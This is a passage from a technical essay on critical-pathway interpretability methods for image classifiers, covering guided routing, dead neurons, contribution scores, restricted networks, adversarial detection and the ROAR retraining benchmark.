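Nobody can try every subset of neurons in a real network. VGG-16 has about 13 million if each position counts separately. A practical substitute dates from 2018, when Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, introduced distillation guided routing. It replaces the zeros and ones with gates, which are numbers that multiply a channel's output at every position. VGG-16 needs only about 4,000 of them. For a single image, the method minimises

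L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + γ·Σ|λ|

where λ stands for the gates and L compares the class probabilities of the gated network with those of the original. The second term is a sparsity penalty that pushes every gate towards zero, with γ = 0.05. All the gates start at 1 and gradient descent adjusts them for 30 steps. They can't become negative, but they can rise as high as 10, so that the surviving channels can make up for the missing ones. The method accepts only gates that leave the top class unchanged, and if it finds none it returns the entire network.

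On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, guided routing kept an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's channels. Two simpler methods, which repeatedly discarded the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the network's answer changed, kept about 89%. Wang and colleagues then switched off selected channels in the full network. Removing the 1% of selected channels with the largest gates (0.13% of all channels) reduced accuracy by 33.84 percentage points, and removing every selected channel reduced it almost to zero. This check distinguishes u from v, because removing the pathways would hardly have affected accuracy if they had consisted mainly of channels that were silent in the original network.

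### How many selected neurons were dead

To show how badly the pruning objective can fail, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm that searches for irrelevant pathways. At each step, it estimates how much the response would change without each neuron, then removes the active neuron with the smallest estimate. An ordinary pruner would remove dead neurons first, because their estimated effect is zero. This algorithm keeps them, and some become active as it removes other neurons.

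The experiment used VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons in the resulting pathways had been dead on the original image. For guided routing started at 1, the share was about 8%. The pathways chosen by contribution contained no dead neurons.

The 69% shows that bad solutions exist, but it is little evidence of how often a sensible pruning method would find them. In 2019, Khakzar and colleagues found that they could remove roughly half the neurons of VGG-16 or ResNet-50 without changing the output. A random selection would therefore contain around 50% dead neurons, compared with 69% for the bad pruner and 8% for guided routing. The 8% may not apply exactly to the original guided routing method, because Wang and colleagues used one gate per channel, while the 2021 paper describes one per neuron.

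The starting values of the gates strongly affected which neurons the pathways contained. Wang and colleagues had started the gates at 1 without discussing the choice. When Khakzar and colleagues started them at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways differed much more from the set of neurons that were originally active.

The likely reason is that only the penalty acts on a dead neuron's gate, because the neuron outputs zero whatever the gate's value. If all the gates start at 1, the search begins with the original network, and the dead neurons' gates start to close. With the published step size and momentum, the penalty alone takes a gate from 1 to zero at about the 29th of the 30 steps. Random gates scale the activations unevenly from the start, so some neurons that were dead in the original network are active before the first step, and the search can select them like any others.

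In the four-neuron network, gates on a1 and a2 turn v into ReLU(λ1 − λ2). With random initial gates, λ1 exceeds λ2 half the time, so v starts active in half the cases. Starting all gates at 1 is safer because v starts inactive, but v can still become active later. The penalty will close the gate on a2, because the output can be preserved without it, and v then becomes active. Once a2 is gone, u and v have equal activations, and the objective is the same whichever one is kept. Until then, u is more active, so its gate is pushed up more strongly and ends higher than v's. With a random start, v's gate can be higher from the beginning.

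### Ranking neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose to drop the search and rank neurons by their contribution to the response in the original network. The direct way would be to remove each neuron in turn and run the network again, which for VGG-16 means about 13 million runs per photograph. They estimate the effect instead:

c = |a · ∂f/∂a|

The gradient ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the response changes with the neuron's activation a, so multiplying it by a estimates how much the response would change if the activation were reduced to zero. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 0.3 gets a contribution of 0.6. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the contributions of all the neurons.

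Their second score uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient on the way from zero to the full activation:

c = a · ∫₀¹ ∂f(αa)/∂a dα

The average uses 50 points, so it takes about 50 times as much computation as using one. The score approximates the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A neuron's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to every possible combination of the other neurons in its layer. Computing it exactly is impractical, since even a layer of 20 neurons has more than 500,000 combinations for each neuron.

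Both scores multiply by the neuron's activation, so a dead neuron scores exactly zero. A pathway that keeps only neurons with positive scores therefore contains no dead ones, which is also why the restricted network behaves linearly close to the input. Khakzar and colleagues also prove that a dead neuron's exact Shapley value is zero, because removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero, and a dead neuron's activation is already zero. But the proof holds the earlier layers fixed, and v became active only when a neuron in an earlier layer went to zero. The proof therefore justifies giving v no credit for the original response, but doesn't show that v is irrelevant once a2 has changed.

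The estimate can also be wrong about active neurons, as the four-neuron network shows. (The gradient of v is taken as zero at the bend of the ReLU, which is the usual convention.)

| Neuron | Activation | Activation × gradient | Actual change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a2 raises the output from 1 to 2, as large a change as removing a1 causes, yet a2 scores zero. Integrated gradients also give it zero if a1 and a2 shrink together. The ranking therefore selects {a1, u}, which is a reasonable account of where the output came from but leaves out a2, the neuron that kept v inactive.

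In 2019, Khakzar and colleagues introduced activation times gradient as a score for approximately solving the pruning objective. They assumed that each neuron could be judged separately, estimated its effect linearly, and removed the neurons with the lowest scores. Two years later they rejected the objective but kept the score. The bad pruner uses the same score, but it spares the dead neurons and recomputes the scores after every removal. Scoring only once, on the unpruned network, keeps neurons that pruning activates out of the pathway. A more thorough search would solve the pruning objective better but might well return a worse pathway. Similarly, Wagner and colleagues' filtered search found better masks because it missed some solutions.

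Both methods rank neurons from all layers together. For integrated gradients, the contributions in each layer add up to the change in response from setting that whole layer to zero, which makes them comparable across layers. But a layer with three million neurons divides its total into smaller shares than a layer with four thousand, so the ranking probably prunes the large early layers more heavily. The two scores disagreed most in the early layers and less towards the output. Guided routing started at 1 also selected pathways fairly similar to those from integrated gradients, which may explain why its pathways seemed meaningful to earlier researchers.

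### Images reconstructed from pathways

A pathway without dead neurons may still not encode the important features. To see what each pathway encoded, Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to it and used gradient descent to generate an image that maximised the response. For a photograph of figs, the full network produced general fig-like features. When the network was restricted to the neurons that the photograph had originally activated, the generated image resembled the photograph. With pathways chosen by contribution at 98% sparsity, only the figs appeared. Pathways from the pruning objective gave images resembling noise, except when guided routing was initialised at 1.

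In another example, they visualised the neuron that each method ranked highest in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird. For both contribution scores, this neuron responded to a bird's eye. For guided routing started at 1, it responded to feathers. The other methods' top neurons had no visible connection to the picture.

These reconstructions come close to the proposed remedy, because each optimises an input on a restricted network. But Khakzar and colleagues warn that this kind of optimisation tends to produce adversarial artefacts without regularisation, so they also constrained the images with two standard protections. Preconditioning changes how the image is represented during optimisation, which makes natural-looking patterns easier to reach. Transformation robustness shifts and distorts the image during optimisation, much like Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts. The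 experiment therefore can't show whether restriction alone prevents adversarial solutions, and it doesn't test an unregularised mask.

The reconstructions provide some evidence about the neurons. All the pathways had the same image constraints, and some still gave noise, so the constraints alone can't have produced the figs. Part of the resemblance to the photograph is less surprising, because each position counts as a separate neuron and a pathway therefore also encodes where the features were in the picture. The evidence is also limited to a few illustrated examples, judged by eye. If a network relied on a texture that means nothing to people, a correct reconstruction might look like noise.

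### The pathways of adversarial inputs

Restricting the network to the original image's critical pathway would work best if adversarial patterns acted through neurons outside that pathway. In a paper on detecting attacks, Wang and colleagues altered photographs so that VGG-16 assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then ran guided routing on the originals and the altered copies. The gates were similar in the lower layers, but in the higher layers the altered image's gates diverged from the original's and came to resemble those of the wrong class. The difference was clear when a tabby cat was altered to be classified as a car wheel, but the pathways were hard to tell apart when the target class was tiger cat.

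A classifier trained on the gates detected the altered images with an AUC between 0.879 and 0.919. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The experiments covered only attacks aimed at a chosen class, because attacks without a target usually change the prediction to a similar class, whose pathways overlap with those of the original class.

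This result follows partly from the method. The gates must preserve the network's prediction, and the network predicts a different class for the altered image. The pathways were therefore almost certain to change near the output, where neurons specialise in classes.

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, choose the pathway without a search. They start at the predicted class's output neuron and keep the fewest inputs whose products of weight and activation add up to at least half of that neuron's value. If a neuron with value 5 receives 3, 2, 1 and −1 from four inputs, the input that supplies 3 is enough. They repeat this for every neuron kept, layer by layer, back to the image. A dead neuron supplies nothing, so this rule leaves it out as well. The method is also faster than guided routing, taking 1.4 seconds per image instead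 of 106 on AlexNet, and 68 instead of 406 on ResNet-50.

They merge the pathways of all the correctly classified training images of a class, then measure how much of a new image's pathway lies inside the merged one. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, normal images scored almost exactly 1 and most adversarial images scored less. In AlexNet the largest drop came in the middle layers, where the convolutional part ends, which is further from the output than the trivial explanation would predict. When compared with the merged pathway of the second most likely class, adversarial images scored higher than normal ones, because the network's second choice for an attacked image is often its true class.

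Qiu and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, 0.85 to 0.86 on AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 on ResNet-50 for most untargeted attacks. It also picked out images of random noise, which took unusual pathways too, with an AUC of 0.91 on AlexNet. They conclude that attacks work by changing normally inactive parts of the network.

"Normally inactive" here refers to connections outside the merged pathway of the class that the attacked image now receives. It doesn't directly identify which neurons were dead on the original photograph. An AUC of 0.86 also leaves considerable overlap, so many attacked images take ordinary-looking pathways, and the attacks were standard ones that didn't try to evade the detector. By contrast, a mask search on a restricted network takes its gradients from that network, so it adapts to the restriction at every step and can follow the gradient to an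 exploit inside the pathway if one exists.

Other measurements show that attacks do use neurons inside the pathway. *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations* (Chen, Jin et al., 2021) scored the 512 neurons in one layer of VGG-19 by activation times gradient, comparing 500 clean CIFAR-10 images with attacked versions. Under almost all the attacks, the most influential neurons lost influence and the least influential gained it.

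*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) measures the change in activations separately for successful and failed attacks and averages the results over five networks trained to resist attacks.

| Neurons important to | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| the true class | −33% | −48% |
| the class predicted after the attack | +33% | (same as the true class) |
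| other classes | +0.2% | −4% |
| no class | −0.2% | −12% |

In the failed attacks, the true class's neurons lost nearly half their activation, but the network's answer didn't change. Changing it seems to also require raising the activation of another class's neurons, which should be harder when the network is restricted to the original pathway. This is the most encouraging evidence here for the remedy. However, the failed attacks may have been on photographs that were harder to attack, and the averages combine networks with very different results.

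Restricting the network to critical pathways may still not hinder a deletion search, because the search only has to lower the score and can do that by suppressing the true class's neurons.

### Masking unimportant neurons as a defence

Kulkarni and Weng also tried restriction as a defence. Their method runs the network twice. The first pass predicts a class, and the second masks every neuron in one late layer except those most important to that class. They keep 50 neurons out of 512 or 640 for small photographs, and 750 out of 2,048 for ImageNet. One of their two ways of ranking neurons is to remove each one and record how much the class's score falls on average.

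An attacker can exploit the first pass. If an altered image already fools the ordinary network, the defence keeps the wrong class's neurons. To counter this, Kulkarni and Weng add a little random noise to the image in the first pass. They counted an image as correctly classified only if it survived all nine of their attacks, some designed for this weakness. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the results were:

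| Neurons kept | Noise in first pass | Accuracy on clean images | Worst-case accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | no | 85.36% | 56.12% |
| all | yes | 84.93% | 56.14% |
| 50 random | yes | 85.33% | 56.15% |
| 50 important | no | 85.33% | 56.12% |
| 50 important | yes | 85.17% | 57.88% |

Masking random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters, but the gain from the defence was small. The attacks lowered this network's accuracy by about 29 points without the defence and about 27 with it. Across all the networks and datasets, worst-case accuracy rose by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Every network had already received some form of adversarial training, so the results don't show that masking would protect a network without such training.

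Unlike this defence, an explainer chooses the pathway from the original photograph before any search begins, so a perturbed image can't make it keep the wrong neurons. It could also restrict every layer instead of one. Kulkarni and Weng found that masking earlier layers sharply reduced accuracy, but they used one mask for a whole class, and a pathway chosen for a single image might reduce it less.

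Restricting the network could even make some adversarial solutions easier to find. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) kept only the neurons that mattered for one class, removing 90% of those in the higher layers. The reduced networks recognised 98.6% of the images of their class but also accepted 11.0% of the images of other classes. Without the competing classes' neurons, a network may need less evidence to predict "robin", so a preservation search that relies on the class probability could succeed with a smaller and less meaningful mask. Khakzar and colleagues choose neurons for a single image rather than a whole class, and their first score also keeps neurons that lowered the response, which may reduce this risk. The printed formula for integrated gradients has no absolute value, so ranking by it would put the neurons that lowered the response last.

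### Pathways in transformers

The experiments on dead neurons used ReLU networks, where a neuron is either exactly zero or active. Most transformers, the design behind current language models and many image classifiers, use smoother functions such as GELU, which bring a negative sum close to zero but almost never exactly to it. These networks therefore have no natural group of dead neurons to exclude, and choosing a pathway requires deciding how small an activation counts as absent. Activation times gradient still works as a score, but it gives neurons with negative sums a small value instead of zero.

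Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, choose one neuron per layer from the parts of the network known as feed-forward blocks. They work from the first layer to the last, each time adding the neuron that most increases a joint score:

score = (w₁ + … + w_N) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂w₁ + … + ∂F/∂w_N) dα

Here w₁ to w_N are the original activations of the chosen neurons, and F is the probability of the correct class. All the activations grow together from zero to their original values as α goes from 0 to 1. The paper reports that images of the same category tend to share a path, and that similar categories have similar paths.

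This joint score doesn't exclude inactive neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations 1 and 0 and constant gradients 1 and 5, ordinary integrated gradients give them 1 and 0, a total of 1. The joint score is (1 + 0) × (1 + 5) = 6, and most of it comes from the inactive neuron's gradient. A neuron that would have a strong effect if activated can therefore enter the path, and these are the neurons an adversarial mask would use. The score may well be useful for finding where a network is sensitive, but it would be a poor choice for restricting a mask search.

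In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial images also affect vision transformers, shifting the regions to which three of them attend. Their detector for such images scored an AUC above 0.95 on six kinds of attack. The result doesn't show which neurons to keep, because attention isn't a pathway of neurons.

A pathway can also consist of connections between blocks. Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total that later blocks take as input, so one can treat every block as connected to every later one and ask which connections matter. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer this way and reports a sparse set of connections behind each of four learned algorithms. These sets are specific to an algorithm, whereas the 2021 suggestion needs a pathway specific to a single input.

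In large language models, the neurons whose removal matters most may be the same for every input. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models, one with over 1.1 billion neurons, and found that masking as few as three neurons could destroy a model's ability to predict text. For each model, the method identified exactly the same neurons whatever text the researchers used. Ranking neurons by the effect of removing them would put these in every input's pathway, although they don't show what distinguishes one input from another. Comparing each pathway with those of unrelated inputs would at least show which neurons are specific to the input being explained.

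## What can be proved about the restricted network

Defining a restricted network requires both a list of critical neurons and a rule for what values the other neurons take as the mask changes the image. That rule determines what one can prove about a mask search. One useful guarantee, that no dead neuron becomes active, can hold for every masked image. But local linearity, which Khakzar and colleagues prove, may hold only very close to the original photograph.

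### Zeroing, freezing and filtering

One can set the neurons outside the pathway to zero, freeze them at their original values, or leave the network unchanged and filter the gradients, as FGVis does. The table also includes the clipping layer that Wagner and colleagues considered and rejected. The table assumes that the pathway contains only neurons that were active on the original image, as pathways chosen by contribution do.

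| Restriction | Score on the original image | Can dead neurons become active? | Can active neurons exceed their original level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside neurons set to zero | Unchanged if all of them were dead, otherwise usually different | No | Yes, inside the pathway |
| Outside neurons frozen | Unchanged | No | Yes, inside the pathway |
| Gradients filtered (FGVis) | Unchanged | Yes, but they pass no signal to the search | Yes, but they pass no signal while above it |
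| Activations clipped in the forward pass | Unchanged | No | No |

Zeroing and freezing have the same effect on a dead neuron, but they differ for active neurons that the pathway leaves out. Suppose a pathway neuron computes ReLU(3·a1 − a2), where a1 and a2 are both 1, so its activation is 2. If a2 is outside the pathway, zeroing it raises the activation to 3 before the mask has changed anything. Another pathway neuron, ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1.5), would fall from 0.5 to zero. A search on a zeroed network can therefore start with some pathway neurons too active and others dead. Khakzar and colleagues found in their 2019 experiments that the output changed significantly once they removed more than 80% of the neurons.

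Freezing avoids this, but frozen neurons can still add to the class score after the mask has deleted the evidence. Suppose the score of 1 is the sum of 0.6 from a pathway neuron and 0.4 from a frozen one. A deletion search can then never bring the score below 0.4, even by removing the whole picture, and a preservation search starts with 0.4 before it keeps any of the picture. This constant doesn't affect the attribution maps in the 2021 paper, because they use only gradients and the gradient of a constant is zero. It would affect a mask search, whose objective includes the score itself.

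### Whether FGVis amounts to removing dead neurons

The 2019 paper describes FGVis as equivalent to pruning every neuron with zero activation. The two methods give the same gradient on the original image, but so does the unmodified network, because a ReLU with a negative input sum passes no gradient. The methods differ only once the image changes.

One difference is that FGVis caps active neurons. For example, the score g = ReLU(2·x2 − x1) is 1 when both pixels are 1, and deleting x1 raises it to 2. The neuron was already active, so removing dead neurons doesn't stop a search from raising the score this way. FGVis blocks the neuron's signal as soon as g exceeds its original value of 1. The 2019 paper leaves out this cap when it describes the defence as passing gradients only through neurons that were active on the original image.

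The other difference is in the forward pass, where FGVis still lets the edge detector h2 raise the score in the two-pixel network. In a deeper network, a newly active neuron also feeds later layers, where it can switch neurons off or push them past their limits. This changes the gradients that FGVis lets through, so the two methods can lead a search in different directions even where no cap applies.

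These differences may have been small in the 2019 experiments, where the perturbations had a maximum length of 0.1. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so a length of 0.1 means a typical change of about 0.002 per number. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one white pixel black is a perturbation about 17 times as long. A mask search makes much larger changes, so the equivalence is less reliable for it.

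The clipping layer does allow a proof that covers large changes. Suppose the score is a constant b plus the last hidden layer's activations h_k multiplied by weights w_k. Clipping keeps every activation between zero and its original value in a ReLU network, so for any masked image e

f(e) ≤ b + Σ w_k·h_k(x), summed only over the neurons with positive weights

No mask can raise the score above the sum of the positive contributions in the original image, but this limit can be well above the original score. If the "limousine" score is 3·h1 − 5·h2 and both neurons have activation 1, the original score is −2 and the limit is 3. A mask that reduces h2 to 0 and leaves h1 at 1 reaches the limit without creating any feature. Clipping therefore prevents a mask from producing an absent class by creating new features, but it can't guarantee that the class stays absent. FGVis doesn't clip the forward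 pass, so it has no such limit.

### The local-linearity propositions

Proposition 4 of the 2021 paper states that if every neuron in the pathway is active on the original image x, the frozen network is linear throughout some ball around x. Within that ball, the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values, with fixed weights. Proposition 5 states that pathways chosen by either contribution score contain only neurons active on x if the cut-off is above zero, because both scores are zero for inactive neurons.

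The proof of Proposition 4 relies on the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so it is linear. Freezing the neurons outside the pathway leaves every pathway neuron with its original input sum, so all of them are still on for x. The remaining step is to find how far the image can move before a pathway neuron switches off.

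Write z for a neuron's input sum on x, and ∇z for the list of rates at which z changes with each pixel. If the image changes by d and the pattern hasn't changed, the new input sum is z + ∇z·d. The neuron switches where this reaches zero. The product ∇z·d can't be larger in size than ‖∇z‖·‖d‖, so the change must have a length of at least

|z| / ‖∇z‖

A change of exactly this length is enough if it points straight towards the switching boundary. The radius of the ball is the smallest such distance among the neurons that respond to the pixels. Since a pathway has finitely many neurons and every z is positive, the radius is positive.

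Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) had derived this radius in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* for networks with ReLU and similar activation functions. They show that each neuron's condition sets a flat boundary in the space of images, so the linear region has flat sides. The ball is the largest one centred on x that fits inside this region.

In the two-pixel network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(3·x2 − 3·x1 − 1) and both pixels are 1, the distances are:

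| Neuron | z | ‖∇z‖ | Distance to switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.71 |
| h2 | −1 | √18 ≈ 4.24 | 0.24 |

The full network has a radius of 0.24. Freezing h2 leaves only h1 and raises the radius to 0.71. But deleting one pixel moves the input by 1, and deleting both moves it by 1.41, so even a one-pixel mask takes the input outside the ball. The linear formula may still hold there, as it does here when deleting one pixel puts the input exactly on the boundary of h1. When both pixels are deleted, the formula gives a score of −1, but the true score is 0.

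By Lee and colleagues' result, the full network is also linear near x as long as no neuron's input sum is exactly zero. A dead neuron with a sum of −1 meets this condition, as does an active one with a sum of 1. Khakzar and colleagues say that pathways from the pruning objective have no guarantee of linearity, since they may contain dead neurons. Under freezing, however, such a pathway also has a positive radius unless one of those neurons is exactly at its threshold. This can happen, for instance, when a neuron has no added constant and covers a completely black patch. Proposition 4 excludes these cases, but it distinguishes the two kinds of pathway less sharply than the paper suggests.

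Freezing doesn't always enlarge the ball either. Suppose a single pixel x = 1 feeds two neurons, a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(x), and the score is u = ReLU(a1 − 0.9·a2) = 0.1. In the full network, a1 and a2 shrink together as the pixel darkens, so nothing switches until x reaches zero, a distance of 1. If a2 is frozen at 1, the amount subtracted from a1 no longer shrinks with it. The score becomes u = ReLU(a1 − 0.9), which switches off when x falls to 0.9, a distance of only 0.1. The printed formula for integrated gradients would keep a1 and freeze a2, because a2 lowers the score and so ranks last.

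Clipping limits the score for every mask, and freezing makes the network linear near the original image x, but one network will rarely have both properties. On x, each active neuron in the clipped network is exactly at its cap, so its activation can fall but not rise. The clipped network therefore usually has a bend at x, and the region around x where it is linear has a radius of zero.

### Masks and the size of the ball

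In larger networks the ball is probably tiny. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports measurements at 10,000 random inputs for several networks during training. The average distance to the nearest boundary was roughly between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. For four layers of 16 neurons, that is between 0.006 and 0.023. A VGG-16 pathway at 90% sparsity has about 1.3 million neurons, so the same rule would give a distance of about a millionth. The rule may not carry over, since freezing changes the gradients and the individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. But the estimate would have to be too small by a huge factor for the ball to include ordinary masks.

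Lee and colleagues developed a training method that enlarges these regions, but using it would change the network being explained.

As the ball grows, it also includes the faint adversarial mask long before it includes the deletion of the real object. In the 10,000-pixel example, suppose every pixel differs from the reference image by 1. Dimming the 5,000 positive pixels by 2% moves the picture by 0.02 × √5,000, or about 1.4, while deleting the 400 pixels of the real object moves it by √400, or 20.

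Many small gains can still add up inside the ball, even though the network is linear there. The 10,000-pixel network has no hidden neurons, so it is linear everywhere and its radius is unlimited, yet a free search raised its score to 50. Lee and colleagues note that, in general, a stable gradient differs from resistance to adversarial examples. A gradient can be both stable and large, and a large gradient makes it easier to change the output with a small perturbation. In the two-pixel network, dimming both pixels to half brightness reduces the score from 1 to 0 without leaving the ball of radius 0.71.

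The propositions are more useful for the purpose Khakzar and colleagues had in mind, which was to use the gradient of the frozen network as an attribution map. A gradient that stays constant nearby is a more dependable summary than one that changes with every small shift. A mask search, however, needs guarantees about large changes. The strongest one that freezing provides is that, with an active-only pathway, no mask of any size can activate a neuron that was dead on the original image, and this doesn't depend on the ball.

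### What the restriction hides

The restriction that provides this guarantee also prevents the search from revealing that something in the image was keeping a neuron dead, as x1 kept h2 dead in the two-pixel network.

*What is Missing?* defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation, an effect researchers call inhibition. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from a concept detector and some other input that activates it when the concept is missing. Standard attributions seldom reveal inhibition, because an image that strongly activates the neuron usually doesn't contain the concept and so has no pixels of it to receive the score.

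The paper tests how common this is in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the final layer before the classifier, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. Patches chosen because they activated the channel least reduced its average activation from 2.98 to 0.94 in VGG19, and from 0.18 to 0.03 in ResNet-50. Random patches, which controlled for how unusual the edited images were, reduced it only to 2.68 and 0.16. In a few ResNet-50 channels that the researchers examined closely, the neurons responded to features of one class and were inhibited by features of similar classes. One of these channels helped distinguish Border Collies from Leonbergers.

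Applying a deletion mask reverses this experiment. If the original image contains the inhibiting patch, removing it raises the neuron's activation, and the rise reflects something the network learned. But the researchers had selected the strongest inhibitors, and the averages don't show how often a neuron's activation fell to zero. The experiment therefore shows that inhibition is common, but not how many of the neurons that are dead on an ordinary photograph are dead because of it.

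A medical example shows why hiding it could matter. The researchers trained a classifier on skin lesions after adding a colourful patch to every benign image and to no malignant one. They also applied a standard correction that penalises the classifier for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign". Because the corrected classifier had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, it recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one.

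Suppose a patch in an image makes the network miss a cancer by silencing hidden neurons that support "malignant". Deleting the patch would raise the "malignant" score, and a doctor trying to understand the error needs to know that. But if the network is restricted to the neurons that were active on the original image, the silenced neurons stay at zero even when the patch is deleted. The patch may then seem to have no effect, in which case the explanation would miss the cause of the error.

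### The reply from the zero baseline

Khakzar and colleagues could reply by citing their lemma that a dead neuron's Shapley value is zero, so the neuron has no share in the response to explain. For the lemma, they compare each neuron's activation with a baseline, a value that stands for the feature being absent, which they set to zero.

The lemma is correct, but its conclusion depends on the baseline. In the two-pixel network, h2 is 0 and enters the score with a weight of 2, so its contribution relative to a baseline b is 2·(0 − b). This is 0 if b = 0, but −4 if b = 2, the value h2 takes when x1 is deleted. Both answers are right: the zero baseline explains how the network built up a score of 1 from nothing, and the baseline of 2 explains why the score was 1 when it could have been 4.

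Shapley values don't settle the matter in favour of zero either, because one can also compute them for pixels. With black as the reference image, x1 has a value of −1.5 and x2 a value of 2.5 in the full network. With h2 held at zero, each pixel has a value of 0.5. Both pairs add up to the score of 1, but only the first reflects x1's inhibition of h2.

Khakzar and colleagues defend the zero baseline on the grounds that a black pixel may be part of an object, whereas a zero activation in a ReLU network represents a missing feature. They argue that such networks encode rare, informative features as rare positive activations, so a zero carries little information. Wagner and colleagues also assume this about zero activations, but they measured how neutral their grey reference image was. They used the entropy of each network's output, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over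 the classes. It was 6.90 for AlexNet, almost the maximum of 6.91, but only 4.08 for GoogLeNet. A reference can therefore be nearly neutral for one network and not for another, and the same may be true of zero activations.

The assumption is reasonable for a neuron that detects beaks, but not for one that responds when something is missing. In the skin example, an inactive "malignant" neuron might be the only sign that the network had detected the patch.

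Dropping the restriction doesn't solve the problem, since the full network allows both features that inhibit the neuron and adversarial solutions. To find encoded absences, *What is Missing?* computes attributions for a class on images of other classes and looks for negative scores. The paper notes that a targeted adversarial attack computes the same kind of gradient. One could run the mask search on both the full and the restricted network, and list the pixels whose deletion raises the score only on the full one. Pasting those pixels into other photographs would help to distinguish inhibiting features from adversarial solutions. A feature that inhibits the neuron should lower the neuron's activation in those photographs too, and by more than a random patch does.

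## Retraining tests of the pixels and perturbations found

Proofs about a restricted network don't show whether the pixels it singles out matter. If the network does worse when those pixels are deleted, the cause may be the unfamiliar grey patches rather than the missing evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore proposed training a new network on the edited pictures. Khakzar and colleagues used this test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), for the closest existing trial of their suggestion.

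### How ROAR works

ROAR evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset. The researcher trains a network, computes a map for every training and test image, and replaces the top-ranked pixels in each image, say the top 30%, with the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network of the same design from random weights on the edited training images and measures its accuracy on the edited test images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates better maps. Hooker and colleagues repeated the procedure for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five new networks each time because training runs vary.

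The new network has trained on grey patches, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore reduced the loss in accuracy from about 76 percentage points to about 13.

Retraining also changed the results for well-known methods. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) all seemed to find important pixels when the network was not retrained, but after retraining they did no better than a random ranking on three datasets, and usually worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the image; SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.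 In the example pictures, these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

ROAR should catch some adversarial solutions that the deletion metric rewards. Suppose a map of the 10,000-pixel picture, which has a real object of 400 pixels, marks 100 lucky pixels in the background. Deleting them lowers the original network's score by 1. But the object is still there, and a new network can learn to recognise it, so ROAR gives the map a poor result.

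Because ROAR retrains the network, it no longer tests the one somebody wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have held the same information. They therefore test several levels of deletion, hoping that accuracy will drop sharply once the last redundant copy of the information is deleted.

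A toy example from Hooker and colleagues shows that the gap can be wider than this. Each data point has 16 features, and the label depends on a hidden signal that is faintly present in only four of them. All 16 also contain much stronger shared noise. They deliberately ranked the 12 features without signal as the most important. Deleting features in this order quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model when it was not retrained, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They consider this a success for ROAR, since the ranking was the worst possible.

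But the original model did use those 12 features. They carry the shared noise, so a linear model can use them to estimate it and subtract it from the four features with signal. Deleting them disrupted that subtraction. The retrained model recovered because it could cancel the noise using only the four remaining features. ROAR correctly found that the 12 features had no information needed to predict the label, but this doesn't show whether the original model relied on them, which matters to someone who wants to know how one network processed one scan.

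### Perturbations on a pruned network

In their 2019 paper, Khakzar and colleagues searched for the small change δ to an image that most increases the network's response:

maximise f_p(x + δ), with ‖δ‖₂ at most 0.1

Here f_p is the network after pruning for that image. They used projected gradient descent, a standard attack, with 20 steps of size 0.01. Each step moves the image in the direction that raises the response, and if the total change is then longer than 0.1, the search scales it back to that length. They then treated the perturbation as an attribution map so that they could use ROAR to test whether it fell on pixels that mattered.

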